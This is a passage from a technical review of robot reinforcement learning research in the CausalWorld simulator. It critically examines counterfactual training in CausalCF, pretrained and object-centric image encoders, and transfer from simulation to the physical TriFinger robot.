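Someone who had not seen the first push could predict only that a block would move either about 4 cm or about 16 cm, with equal probability.

He and colleagues rely on a ranking of causal questions associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are observing, intervening and imagining alternatives. By a theorem about this ranking, answers at one level do not in general settle questions at the next. They conclude that an agent needs counterfactuals to learn the full causal model, and that this will make it more robust. The theorem does not support the claim about robustness. To push a cube well, a robot has to predict what its next push will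 do, which is a question about an intervention. It can estimate the cube's weight from earlier pushes without asking how they might have gone differently.

### The model borrowed from CoPhy

The network comes from *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of simulated block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. Each example consists of an opening scene (A), the six seconds that follow (B), the opening scene with one object moved or removed (C), and what follows from C (D). The masses and friction are the same in both versions but aren't visible in the images. The network receives A, B and C and must predict D. CoPhy requires exact positions, while most similar benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about videos, as *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) points out.

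One part of the network processes A and B step by step and compresses them into one vector per object. A second part starts from C and uses these vectors to predict how the objects move. The network's only training signal is its prediction error. Baradel and colleagues chose scenes in which the hidden properties change the outcome, so the network can predict well only if the vectors contain information about those properties.

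To test whether the vectors encoded each block's mass and friction, a simple linear classifier was trained to predict both from the block's vector, with the network frozen. With two possible masses and two possible friction values, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 65.7% of the time in one setting and 68.9% in another. Access to B also improved the predictions, much more in collisions than in three-block towers. The average error in collisions was 0.17, against 0.70 for networks that had only C. In the towers it was 0.29, against 0.32.

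### What changed in CausalWorld

He and colleagues replaced the images with structured observations and used a ready-made pushing agent to generate the examples. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent acts for 30 time steps, which gives A and B.
2. The program moves the goal, which gives C.
3. The agent acts for another 29 steps, which gives D.
4. The network predicts D, and its error is used to adjust it.

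The new agent began to learn after 600 rounds. According to Tom He's April 2022 dissertation, on which the paper is based, the program drew three block masses from space A and combined each with five goals.

The network has much less need to learn about hidden properties in this set-up than in CoPhy. Each action lasts 0.012 seconds, so 30 steps cover only the first 0.36 seconds of a ten-second episode. If the fingers have not pushed the cube by then, the recording contains no information about its weight. The dissertation gives the short recordings as a reason for disappointing results in stacking, but the same objection applies to pushing.

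The goal is also an odd thing to change, because it is only a marker and moving it affects D only by changing where the agent goes. The network does not receive the agent's actions, so to predict D it has to predict the agent's behaviour as well as the physics.

The published pseudocode raises two more doubts:

- It does not return the robot and the cube to their starting positions before recording D. Read literally, D is what happened next under a new goal, and not what would have happened instead.
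- It sets the block's mass with a command that lasts for one episode, but resets the environment after every round. If the released code does the same, only 3 of the 600 rounds used a block of non-default mass.

### The four variants

After these 600 rounds, the program saves the network's vector and appends it to every observation the new agent receives. The agent learns with SAC for 7 million time steps, or about 8,400 episodes. In the full version of CausalCF, training returns to counterfactual prediction after 1.5 million steps and then every 500,000 steps. These later rounds use the new agent's behaviour, and each produces a new vector.

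He and colleagues compared four variants on Pushing:

| Variant | New goal every episode | Added vector | Fractional success in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | no | none | above 0.9 |
| Intervention only | yes | none | about 0.8 |
| CausalCF without updates | yes | fixed | above 0.9 |
| Full CausalCF | yes | updated | above 0.9 |

The agent with no intervention had the easiest task and passed 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps. Among the three agents that trained on changing goals, which are the fairest to compare, both agents with a vector did better than the one without. Full CausalCF learned more slowly than the version without updates, because it had to adjust each time its vector changed.

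Full CausalCF scored as well as or better than the other variants on ten of the twelve protocols. The scores appear in bar charts by He and colleagues, without numerical values.

All four variants did worse in space B, and also when the block started in a new pose. He and colleagues attributed the weaker results with new poses to the unfamiliar first grasp. Those results are surprising because Ahmed and colleagues had found that agents trained on similar tasks coped well with new starting poses in space A. The difference may be partly due to scoring. Ahmed and colleagues used the score at the last time step, whereas He and colleagues used a measure that, according to CausalWorld's *Metrics*, adds up fractional success over the whole episode. An agent that needs four of its ten seconds to bring the cube to the goal can score 1 on the first measure but only about 0.6 on the second, if the second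 is expressed as an average. A new starting pose could therefore lower the second score just by making the push take longer.

He and colleagues then gave the vector learned in Pushing to a new agent learning Picking. This agent passed 0.9 in training after about 2.5 million steps, while an agent without the vector levelled off at about 0.8 after 3 million. The agent with the vector did as well as or better than the agent without it on eight of the twelve protocols.

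### Does the vector capture causal mechanisms?

He and colleagues say that the Picking result confirms that the vector captures causal mechanisms that hold across tasks. This is hard to believe given how the agent uses the vector. In CoPhy, the network calculates a new vector for each scene, so a heavy block and a light block can have different vectors. In CausalCF, the agent receives the same saved vector in every episode until the next update, and throughout the tests. The agent therefore can't use the vector to distinguish a 15-gram block from a 100-gram block.

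A constant input adds nothing that the policy could not learn without it. If x is the ordinary observation and c the vector, the first layer of the policy network calculates

W·x + V·c + b,

where W and V are learned weights and b is a learned constant, called the bias. Since c does not change, V·c is also a constant, and the layer is equivalent to one without the vector and with a bias of b + V·c. Any policy that the agent can express with the vector, it can also express without it.

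The vector could still affect how quickly the agent learns. The extra weights change the network's starting point and let the combined bias change faster during training. That might explain why all three agents with a vector trained better than their counterparts. But a vector of random numbers, which contains no knowledge of physics, could have the same effect.

A control with a random vector would therefore be the most useful addition to the study. The dissertation discusses starting an agent with a random vector, but only as a way to train without a ready-made agent. *Zeva* (2026) reports a similar check on a robot whose policy receives a signal about how actions change objects. With the closest matching signal from another task, the robot picked up a test tube in 95% of attempts and poured water in 80%. With a randomly chosen signal, success fell to 55% and 45%, so the content of the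 signal mattered. For CausalCF, the random vector would have to be in place from the start of training, because a policy that has adapted to one constant may fail with another even if both are meaningless.

He and colleagues also did not repeat the classifier test from CoPhy, which would show whether their network extracts mass at all. The dissertation is more cautious than the paper in saying that nobody can yet determine whether CausalCF captured all the causal mechanisms.

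### One agent or several?

He and colleagues do not say how many random seeds they used, and they describe each variant as if it were a single agent. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, trained five agents for each setting. SAC agents can learn at quite different speeds from one seed to the next, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 could be partly luck.

Testing on twelve protocols does not make up for missing seeds, because an agent that happens to learn well will probably do well on many protocols at once. Even if the protocols were independent, the Picking result would be weak evidence. Twelve coin tosses give eight or more heads about 19% of the time, and the count of eight includes ties.

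The ready-made agent is a smaller problem. CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.actors.pushing_policy* describes it as a PPO policy trained with several goals, so it had already practised the task the new agents had to learn. The 7 million steps don't include its training, which undermines the claim that CausalCF learns the causal structure from scratch. But the ready-made agent is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because the new agent never copies its actions and a constant vector can pass on very little skill.

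### Stacking, and a second test on all twelve protocols

The dissertation includes a Stacking2 experiment that the paper leaves out. After 7 million steps, CausalCF did about as well as the SAC agents of 2020 had after 10 million, but those agents had not solved the task. Its score was still rising when training ended. CausalCF could not use the vector from Pushing, because the vector's length depends on the number of blocks.

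Abdallah, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference as an Inductive Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, a student project at Purdue University, ran the published CausalCF code again. They trained agents on Picking and tested them on all twelve protocols. Their scores are also in charts, but they describe the pattern:

| Protocols | SAC without intervention | CausalCF with intervention |
|---|---|---|
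| P0 (no change) | almost perfect | close to 1 |
| P1 (block mass, space A) | fairly good | close to 1 |
| P3 (block size, space A) | fairly good | good |
| P5 (goal pose, space A) | poor | good |
| P6 to P9 (several changes) | poor | much lower than on P0 to P5 |
| P10 and P11 (all variables) | almost zero | low |

The improvement on P5 is not evidence that the vector helps, because the CausalCF agent had trained with changing goals and the SAC agent had not. Ahmed and colleagues had already shown that training with changing goals is enough to teach an agent to handle new ones. Abdallah and colleagues list a model trained with changing goals and no vector, but they do not report its Picking results.

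They also found that the version with repeated updates did worse than the other CausalCF version from P6 onwards, the reverse of the original ranking. However, their descriptions of the two versions contradict each other, so it is unclear which settings each one used. They also do not report the number of seeds.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report that their method, OILCA, earned a return of 580 in Pushing in space A, where the best rival method earned 436. OILCA's return was 30% lower in space B, at 405, which shows that it was still sensitive to changes in friction and stage colour.

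CausalCF makes counterfactual predictions during training, but its policy never uses them to choose an action. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a newer robot system that estimates the hidden physical state from what has already happened, predicts the results of several possible actions from that state, and uses the predictions to choose one.

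## Pretrained image representations and transfer to the physical robot

Most of the agents described so far received exact positions from the simulator, but a physical robot needs cameras to find the block. Wang and Jin's agents never learned to push a block from camera images. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a pretrained encoder that turns each image into a few numbers. They tested the agents on unfamiliar colours, an unfamiliar shape and a real robot. They used 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, compared with 180 agents in the original CausalWorld experiment, to learn which properties of an encoder lead to agents that generalize.

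### Reaching and pushing with one finger

The study uses an adapted version of CausalWorld in which only one finger moves, so an action is three numbers instead of nine. In the reaching task, the fingertip must reach an immovable cube placed in a new position each episode. In the pushing task, the finger must move the cube to a new goal each episode. The rewards closely follow CausalWorld's dense rewards.

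| | Reaching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Practice per policy | 400,000 steps (about 2,400 episodes) | 3 million steps (about 9,000 episodes) |
| Encoders | 240 | 96 |
| Policies per encoder | 20 | 10 |
| Total policies | 4,800 | 960 |

Träuble and colleagues then trained all 5,760 policies again with an extra penalty on the policy network, for a total of 11,520. Training them all took about 87 years of processor time, an average of 66 hours per policy.

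Each policy receives ten numbers from the encoder, along with the exact angles and speeds of the finger's joints and, in the pushing task, the exact position of the goal. It needs the image only to determine the cube's position and orientation. This is much easier than CausalWorld's own pixel mode, where images are the agent's only input.

The policies learn with SAC while the encoder stays frozen, so training a policy longer will not correct the encoder's errors, such as encoding the wrong position for a yellow cube.

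The score for reaching runs from 0, if the fingertip ends no closer than it started, to 1, if it touches the centre of one of the cube's faces. The score for pushing is the overlap between the cube and the goal. Träuble and colleagues regard pushing as visibly solved at about 0.8, a looser standard than CausalWorld's 0.9. If a 6.5 cm cube is off along only one axis, a threshold of 0.8 allows an error of 1.3 cm, compared with 0.65 cm at 0.9.

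### How the encoders learned

Every encoder in the study is one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each image from 49,152 values (128 × 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel) to ten, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from those ten. The training images don't need labels, because each reconstruction is compared with the original image.

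For each of the ten numbers, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder gets a random draw z from the resulting bell curve. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The part before the minus sign rises as the decoder's picture gets closer to the original image x. The sum is a penalty on the information passed to the decoder. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it carries no information about the image. If the encoder outputs μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 for some image, the decoder receives fairly precise information, and the penalty is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 2.3. The factor β multiplies the penalty, so β = 4 raises it to about 9.2. With β = 1, the whole expression is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

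The encoder keeps a detail only if it improves the reconstructed image enough to outweigh the penalty for encoding it. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2023) reports that some encoders trained with β = 4 stopped encoding the cube's rotation, which changes few pixels. Their decoders drew a cylinder, which is roughly what a cube looks like averaged over all its rotations. Such an encoder would still work well for reaching, where only the cube's position matters.

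The training images show the simulated finger and a single cube. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles, the cube's two floor coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The dataset has a million simulated images and more than 1,800 photographs of the real robot, all labelled with the true values of these factors. The encoders were trained only on simulated images.

The researchers trained 240 encoders to get a varied collection. They used every combination of three values of β (1, 2 and 4), two ways of introducing β (at full strength or gradually), images with or without added noise, and two training methods, with ten random seeds for each combination.

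### What disentanglement is supposed to do

An encoder can record the same information in more or less convenient forms. For example, it could record a cube's position p and colour c as the two numbers p and c, or as p + c and p − c. Either pair is enough to recover p and c, but a change of colour alters both numbers in the second pair. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers reflects at most one factor, such as position or colour.

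Many researchers expected disentanglement to help with generalization. If a red cube becomes green, only one number in a disentangled representation changes, and a policy that ignores that number would act as before. If the representation instead contains p + c and p − c, the policy has to cancel out the colour, and may have learned to do so only for the colours it saw in training.

The two training methods encourage this to different degrees. Half the encoders were ordinary β-VAEs, trained on single images. The other half were trained with Ada-GVAE, which uses pairs of images that share some factors. The pairs provide some information about which factors can vary separately.

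Dittadi measures the result with the DCI disentanglement score, which is computed by training a model to predict each factor from the ten numbers and recording how much each prediction relies on each number. The score is 1 if every number matters for only one factor. Encoders trained on pairs often scored above 0.99, while none of the β-VAEs learned a disentangled representation, so the study had good examples of both disentangled and entangled representations.

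### From familiar colours to the real robot

CausalWorld's preset colour ranges differ in brightness. Träuble and colleagues replaced them with twelve evenly spaced hues and split these between the encoder and the policy. The encoders trained on eight hues and the policies on four of those eight. This creates a ladder of increasingly unfamiliar tests:

| Test | Object | Colour | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
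| Training conditions | cube | the policy's four colours | nothing |
| Colours new to the policy | cube | the encoder's other four colours | the policy has not met them |
| Colours new to the encoder | cube | the remaining four colours | neither network has met them |
| Sphere, three versions | sphere | each of the three colour sets in turn | the shape, for both networks |
| Real robot | cube or sphere | several | real camera images and real hardware |

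The best idea in the design is the distinction between the colours used to train the policy and those used to train the encoder. If a policy fails on a colour its encoder was trained on, the ten numbers are still accurate and the failure comes from the policy. If the colour is also new to the encoder, the numbers themselves may be wrong, giving the policy bad information about the cube. Dittadi shows pictures in which the decoder redraws a cube of an unfamiliar colour in a familiar one, often with the wrong rotation, even though the original rotation was not unusual.

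These tests also fill a gap in CausalWorld's twelve protocols, none of which changes colour by itself.

In training conditions, the reaching policies scored almost perfectly and nearly all the pushing policies learned their task well. The 2020 agents had needed exact block positions to learn pushing.

### Which measures predicted generalization

Training a policy is slow, so it would be useful to predict which encoders will lead to high rewards. Träuble and colleagues compared several measures of each encoder with the rewards of the policies later trained on it. The table shows rank correlations for fully trained reaching policies without the extra penalty. A value of 1 means that the measure and the rewards rank the encoders identically, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

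| Measure of the encoder | Reward on training colours | Reward on colours new to the policy | Reward on colours new to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Predicting the factors, familiar images | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.34 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Predicting the factors, colours new to the encoder | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Predicting the factors, real photographs | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

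The measures that work on familiar images help predict how well a policy handles familiar colours, and are slightly less helpful for colours new only to the policy. They are useless for colours also new to the encoder. Similarly, policies with higher training rewards tended to do better on colours new only to the policy, but not on colours also new to the encoder.

The measure that did predict success under this larger shift is a cheap test with four steps:

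1. Take the frozen encoder and the images that show the policy's training colours.
2. Train a small network for each factor to predict its true value from the encoder's ten numbers.
3. Test these networks on images with the shift of interest, such as colours new to the encoder.
4. Average the errors over all factors except the one that was shifted on purpose. The smaller the error, the better the encoder.

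Learning to reach takes about a thousand times as much computing as this test, and learning to push takes about ten times as much as learning to reach. Most of the test's predictive power comes from the factors that describe the cube's position and rotation. The agent gets the finger's joint angles directly, so it doesn't matter much whether the encoder encodes them correctly.

The test's success is not very surprising. To reach a cube, a policy has to work out where the cube is from the ten numbers, and the test measures whether a similar network can do that under the same conditions. Dittadi suggests that this similarity to the policy matters. The small neural networks resemble the policy, while a predictor built from decision trees and tested on familiar images showed no correlation with reward under either colour shift.

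The two shifts do not have to match exactly, however. Errors on real photographs predicted rewards for new colours in simulation with a correlation of 0.63, although switching to photographs and changing colours are quite different shifts. The pattern also held for pushing.

A high rank correlation shows which encoders are better, but not whether any of them is good enough. All 240 encoders had the same basic design and training images, so the measure has not been shown to work on a more varied collection. It also uses still images, which contain no information about a cube's weight, so two encoders with the same score could lead to policies that cope very differently with a heavy cube.

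Researchers are still looking for easy-to-measure predictors of this kind. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) tests whether a property of simulated ultrasound images is related to a policy's success on a real scanning robot.

### Why disentanglement did not help

For colours new to the encoder, disentanglement was unrelated to reward. This makes sense because an encoder that represents the image incorrectly cannot be relied on to separate the factors.

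Disentanglement should have helped most with colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder, and there the study did find a weak correlation between success and some disentanglement scores. But disentangled encoders also tend to be more informative, meaning that a small network can predict the factors from them more accurately. To account for this, Träuble and colleagues predicted the success of each encoder's policies from that of the five encoders closest to it in informativeness. Disentanglement explained none of the difference that remained.

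This conflicts with an earlier result from the same project. Small networks that only had to predict the factors did reliably well on colours new to them if the representation was perfectly disentangled, but their performance varied a lot otherwise. Dittadi argues that each of those networks had an easy task to learn, because it had to find one relevant number and ignore the other nine. A reaching policy has to combine the cube's position with three joint angles, and learns from a much noisier signal.

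Another possible reason is that training gives the policy no strong incentive to ignore colour, which never affects the reward. The policy network starts with random weights on all its inputs, and training on four colours may leave some of the weight on colour in place. A fifth colour would then change the policy's behaviour, even if the encoder cleanly separates colour from position.

The extra penalty tested this idea by pushing the weights in the network's first layer towards zero, which should make the policy drop inputs it doesn't need. Policies with the penalty generalized better to both sets of new colours. The penalty reduced training reward negligibly for reaching but considerably for pushing. Even with the penalty, disentanglement had no clear benefit.

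Disentangled encoders showed no clear benefit on these two tasks, which need little from the image besides the cube's position. In the charts, policies with the most disentangled encoders sometimes did slightly better on average, but the differences were within the margin of error, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Encoders trained on images with random noise gave clearly better results for colours new to the encoder. In Dittadi's examples, these encoders still redraw an unfamiliar cube in a familiar colour, but they usually get its position and rotation right.

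### Replacing the cube with a sphere

No encoder had ever met an object other than a cube. Träuble and colleagues took 960 reaching policies and put an immovable sphere in the cube's place:

| Colour of the sphere | Policies that came within 5 cm on average | Average success score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's training colours | all | about 95% |
| New to the policy | more than 98.5% | – |
| New to the encoder | almost 70% | above 80% |

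The researchers call this surprising. The first two rows suggest that a new shape did little harm if the encoder had seen the colour in training, while the third shows a marked drop when both colour and shape were new.

The shape may not matter much for this task. A sphere on the floor covers roughly the same patch of the image as a cube in the same place. If the encoder represents the sphere as a cube but encodes its position correctly, the finger will still reach it.

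A round object is harder to handle when it can move, because it rolls. The sphere in this test could not move, and there was no pushing version of it, so the change of shape was only a change in appearance.

The 5 cm threshold is also fairly loose. The rewards measure distance to the object's centre, and if the threshold is measured the same way, the fingertip can stop up to 1.75 cm short of the face of a 6.5 cm cube. If the threshold is measured to the object's surface, the fingertip can stop up to 5 cm short, almost the width of the cube.

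### On the real robot

Träuble and colleagues next tested zero-shot transfer by running 960 reaching policies, ten seeds for each of 96 encoders, on a physical robot with no further training. Each policy tried to reach a red cube in two positions that were far apart. Red was one of the training colours, but the images still count as new to the encoder because photographs differ so much from simulated images.

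Many of the policies did well. The researchers don't give an overall success rate for the 960, and concentrate on which ones succeeded:

- Policies that coped with colours new to the encoder in simulation tended to cope with the real robot too.
- Encoders that did well on the cheap prediction test tended to produce successful policies, especially if the test used real photographs.
- The quality of the decoder's pictures of simulated scenes was a weaker guide, but this measure needs no labels.
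- Training the encoder with noisy images helped here as well.

For a harder test, the team picked 50 policies whose encoders had predicted the factors well from real photographs. They ran these policies with a green and a blue cube in four positions. About 80% of the policies ended an average of less than 5 cm from the cube across the positions. Many also reached a green sphere, which differed from the training object in both shape and colour.

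The 80% rate is for a hand-picked group of policies, not a typical one. Selecting them used labelled photographs of the real robot, so the project needed some real data even though the policies trained entirely in simulation. This is reasonable, since a few labelled photographs take far less effort to collect than thousands of robot trials. But someone without such photographs should expect a lower rate if the correlations hold.

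Träuble and colleagues stress that they used no domain randomisation. Unlike most attempts at transfer, theirs did not randomise the lighting, the camera or the physics. They did change the cube's colour among four options in every episode, which is a small amount of randomisation in the property that the later tests varied most.

The evidence for pushing is much weaker. The researchers again chose encoders trained with noise and policies that scored well on real photographs. They show three episodes in which the finger pushes a real cube to its goal, with more on the project's website. These episodes show that a policy trained in an adapted CausalWorld can push a real cube, but the researchers give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably it does so.

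Dittadi uses these findings to propose a procedure for saving robot time. A team would train many encoders, rank them with the prediction test on real photographs, and train policies only for the best ones. It would then discard the policies that fail on new colours in simulation and run the rest on the robot.

### Appearance changed, but not mass or friction

The researchers controlled only shifts in how the object looked. In simulation, they never made the cube heavier, changed the floor's friction or weakened a motor. A heavier cube could not have affected the reaching task, because the cube did not move.

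The physical robot differs from the simulator in mass, friction, motor response, lighting and camera all at once, and nobody measured how large these differences were. If a pushing policy fails on the robot, there is no way to tell whether it misjudged the cube's position or its weight. CausalWorld's separate interventions should solve this problem, but they are available only in simulation.

These experiments therefore measure a different ability from Wang and Jin's tests with heavy blocks, or those of Sontakke and colleagues. In those tests, the agents knew exactly where the block was and had to cope with an unfamiliar weight. Here the agents had to find an unfamiliar-looking object whose weight hardly mattered, so success at one task is no evidence of success at the other.

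### Encoders trained on everyday images

Träuble and colleagues trained their encoders on images of one robot. One can instead use a large encoder already trained on photographs and videos of many kinds of scenes. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, tested five such encoders on several robots, including a TriFinger that had to push a cube.

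The policies learned by copying 30 demonstrations from an expert policy. The researchers trained one set in simulation and another on the real robot, with three random seeds and 12 combinations of start and goal. The table gives average success in percent:

| Encoder | Trained and tested in simulation | Trained in simulation, tested on the robot | Trained and tested on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
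| R3M | 31 | 11 | 34 |
| CLIP | 31 | 8 | 38 |
| MVP | 44 | 5 | 46 |
| VC-1 Base | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| VC-1 Large | 41 | 2 | 38 |

When the encoders were paired with policies learned in simulation, transfer to the physical robot failed almost completely. The three encoders that did best in simulation did worst after transfer, although differences of a few points mean little with so few trials. The encoders themselves worked on real images, since policies that learned from real demonstrations scored about as well on the robot as their counterparts did in simulation.

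These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2021 study, which they seem to contradict. The earlier policies learned from thousands of practice episodes instead of imitating 30, their encoders were specialised for this robot, and the researchers used real photographs to help choose the encoders. The real-robot success rates published in 2021 are also for reaching, which is an easier task.

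The amount of practice may be an important part of the explanation. Only one of the five tasks Silwal and colleagues studied transferred well, a navigation task in which a wheeled robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. It was also the only task whose policies were trained by reinforcement learning, for 600 million steps in 800 simulated scenes. With the largest encoder, the real robot succeeded in 90% of attempts.

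### Other routes from simulation to the TriFinger

He and colleagues write that transfer to the physical robot is easy because CausalWorld simulates the TriFinger realistically, but they did not try it. The best-known transfer results on the robot come from other simulators.

*Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (Allshire, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) trained policies in Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of simulations in parallel on one graphics processor. Training took 4 billion steps in about a day, while the longest runs in the 2020 CausalWorld experiment took 100 million. The robot had to pick up a cube and bring it to within 2 cm and 22 degrees of a target pose. The best policy, trained in North America and run on a robot in Germany, succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials. Three variants had success rates between 55% and 77.5%. *Isaac Gym*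 (2021), the paper on the simulator, reports a mean success rate of 55% for the task.

Allshire and colleagues cited CausalWorld in support of one idea, a reward for bringing the fingers to the object. They switched this reward off after 50 million steps because the robot also had to learn to let go. Their domain randomisation covered the physical variables missing from the 2021 encoder study. They varied the cube's mass and friction by 30% in either direction and the table's friction by 50%. Separate tracking software supplied the cube's position, so the policy did not have to interpret images.

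The Real Robot Challenge, a competition held in 2020 and 2021, had its own simulator, which ran on the same physics engine as CausalWorld. Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021), in *Real Robot Challenge*, describe CausalWorld as a more advanced version of this simulator, with adjustable masses, sizes and colours. Teams qualified in the simpler simulator before they got remote access to real robots. *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022) explains that teams could use the real robots to test policies learned in simulation.

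The competition published accumulated error scores instead of success rates. In 2020 the winning teams relied on hand-programmed movements. In 2021 a reinforcement learning team won the task of moving a cube through a series of targets, with a median score of −11,586. Over the usual 120,000 time steps, that is equivalent to an average error of 7.5 cm to one side of the target with the cube at the right height, though the average includes travel time. The winning robot dropped the cube more often than the runner-up's, but Bauer and colleagues note that it moved faster and recovered quickly. No team solved the final task, arranging 25 dice in a pattern.

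No published result appears to show a policy trained in unmodified CausalWorld running on a physical robot. Ahmed and colleagues raised this possibility, and the one-finger policies of Träuble and colleagues came closest. No new TriFinger transfer results seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but work on zero-shot transfer has continued with other robot hands. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) reports 17 successful grasps in 25 attempts with an arm and hand combination that its original simulation policy had not trained on.

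## Object-based agents that learn to reach from images

The one-finger policies of Träuble and colleagues found the cube with a camera, but the simulator gave them the finger's joint angles. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, took those readings away and put several cubes in the arena. Later studies have reused their reaching task, which has four rules:

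- One finger can move, and the other two stay upright. An action is three numbers, one position for each of the finger's joints.
- The cubes differ in size and start in random places. The blue one is the target, and the green, yellow and red ones are distractors.
- The agent earns a reward only if the finger touches the target first. Touching a distractor ends the episode with no reward.
- The agent's only input is an image of 64 × 64 pixels.

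The agent therefore has to work out from the image where both its own finger and the cubes are. The finger is thin and covers few of the 4,096 pixels, so quite different joint positions can look almost the same.

### One vector per object

Träuble and colleagues' encoders compressed the whole image into one vector. An object-centric representation has a separate vector, or slot, for each object. Yoon and colleagues compared the two kinds of representation in a flat world of coloured shapes, where the agent had to move to a blue square. When the square was the only object, an agent with a variational autoencoder succeeded in 99.9% of episodes and an agent with slots in 99.7%. With three objects, the autoencoder agent dropped to 68.6% while the slot agent stayed at 99.2%. This may be one reason a single vector was enough for Träuble and colleagues, whose scenes contained only one cube.

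Most of the encoders in these studies find the objects with slot attention:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location.
2. The slots start as random vectors.
3. Each location is shared out among the slots. If mᵢₖ measures how well location i matches slot k, that slot's share is aᵢₖ = exp(mᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mᵢⱼ).
4. Each slot is updated with the average features of the locations, weighted by its shares. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, three times in the encoders for the reaching task.

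The slots' shares of each location add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. If there are only two slots and they match a location with scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of it.

The encoder learns by reconstruction, like a variational autoencoder. This does not guarantee that each slot corresponds to one physical object, so a slot can cover two cubes or half of one.

### How much the slots helped

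Yoon and colleagues gave PPO agents different encoders and trained each agent for 2 million steps, with three random seeds. Four of their five tasks used the flat world. The agent had to go to the blue square, push it to a goal, find the one object without a duplicate, or find the one object with a unique colour or shape. The table gives success rates for a selection of the encoders:

| Agent's input | Go to target | Push target | Find odd object | Find odd property |
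|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| One vector, convolutional network trained with the policy | 0.987 | 0.784 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| One vector, pretrained autoencoder | 0.674 | 0.340 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| One vector per image patch, pretrained | 0.901 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.219 |
| Slots from SLATE | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Slots from Slot Attention | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
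| Slots from IODINE | 0.916 | 0.003 | 0.698 | 0.624 |

The slots clearly helped when the agent had to compare objects with one another, but an ordinary convolutional network did just as well when the agent only had to go to a known target.

The policy also has to treat the slots as a set. Yoon and colleagues normally combined them using a transformer, a network that lets each slot exchange information with the others. When they used a plain network instead, the success rate at finding the odd property fell from 0.98 to 0.229.

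On the CausalWorld task, the SLATE agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate than agents with a convolutional network or an autoencoder, and it did at least as well as an agent given the exact state. It did so even though SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and did not capture the finger accurately. The flat-world results would have suggested little benefit from slots, because the task is a three-dimensional version of going to the target. Yoon and colleagues published the CausalWorld results as learning curves and tested only one object-centric encoder on the robot.

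### New numbers and colours of objects

Yoon and colleagues ran their generalization tests only in the flat world. Adding objects reduced performance only slightly. Agents trained with three distractors still reached the target in about 91% of episodes with five, whether they used SLATE or a convolutional network. In the odd-object task, the SLATE agent scored 0.950 with the usual four objects and 0.923 with six.

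New colours had a larger effect, though it depended on the task. When three of the four colours were new but the target stayed blue, the SLATE agent's success at reaching it fell only from 0.937 to 0.893, and the convolutional agent's success did not fall. In the odd-object task, where the agent has to compare colours, two new colours cut the SLATE agent's success from 0.950 to 0.647. Success for the agent given the exact state fell from 0.933 to 0.183. Its input gave each colour as an index number, and the new colours' numbers had not appeared in its training.

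Two further experiments suggest that the failure came from the policy rather than the encoder. In the odd-property task, the SLATE agent scored 0.927 on familiar colours. On colours new to the policy, it scored 0.567 if the encoder had met them in pretraining and 0.590 if it had not, so the encoder's experience made no real difference. When Yoon and colleagues trained policies on objects whose colours and shapes were all new to the encoder, the agents still scored 0.963 and 0.9 on the two comparison tasks. In Träuble and colleagues' study, by contrast, colours new to the encoder reduced performance most.

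Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023), in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic*, found a case where the encoder did matter. In another two-dimensional environment, their agent failed to learn a task within 400,000 steps when some objects had colours that were absent from its frozen encoder's training images. It learned the task when the encoder kept training alongside the policy. The encoders' training images may explain why the results differ. Yoon and colleagues' encoder was trained on four shapes in four colours in many combinations, while this one was trained on a red circle, a blue triangle and a green square that never changed colour.

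### Planning with slots

Yoon and colleagues' agents were model-free. The agent ROCA, by Ugadiarov and colleagues, adds a world model that predicts how the slots will change. It estimates the value of an action a as

Q(z, a) = R(z, a) + γ V(z + Δz),

where z is the current set of slots, Δz the predicted change, R the predicted reward and V the estimated value of the resulting scene. On the reaching task with the original colours, ROCA overtook all its rivals after 200,000 steps, including Yoon and colleagues' agent. That agent did badly when the cubes were violet, orange, yellow and cyan, even though its encoder had trained on those colours. Ugadiarov and colleagues suspect that the encoder was not good enough.

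ROCA looks one step ahead. ObjectZero, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, looks further, using a method that simulates many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. It chooses each movement as follows:

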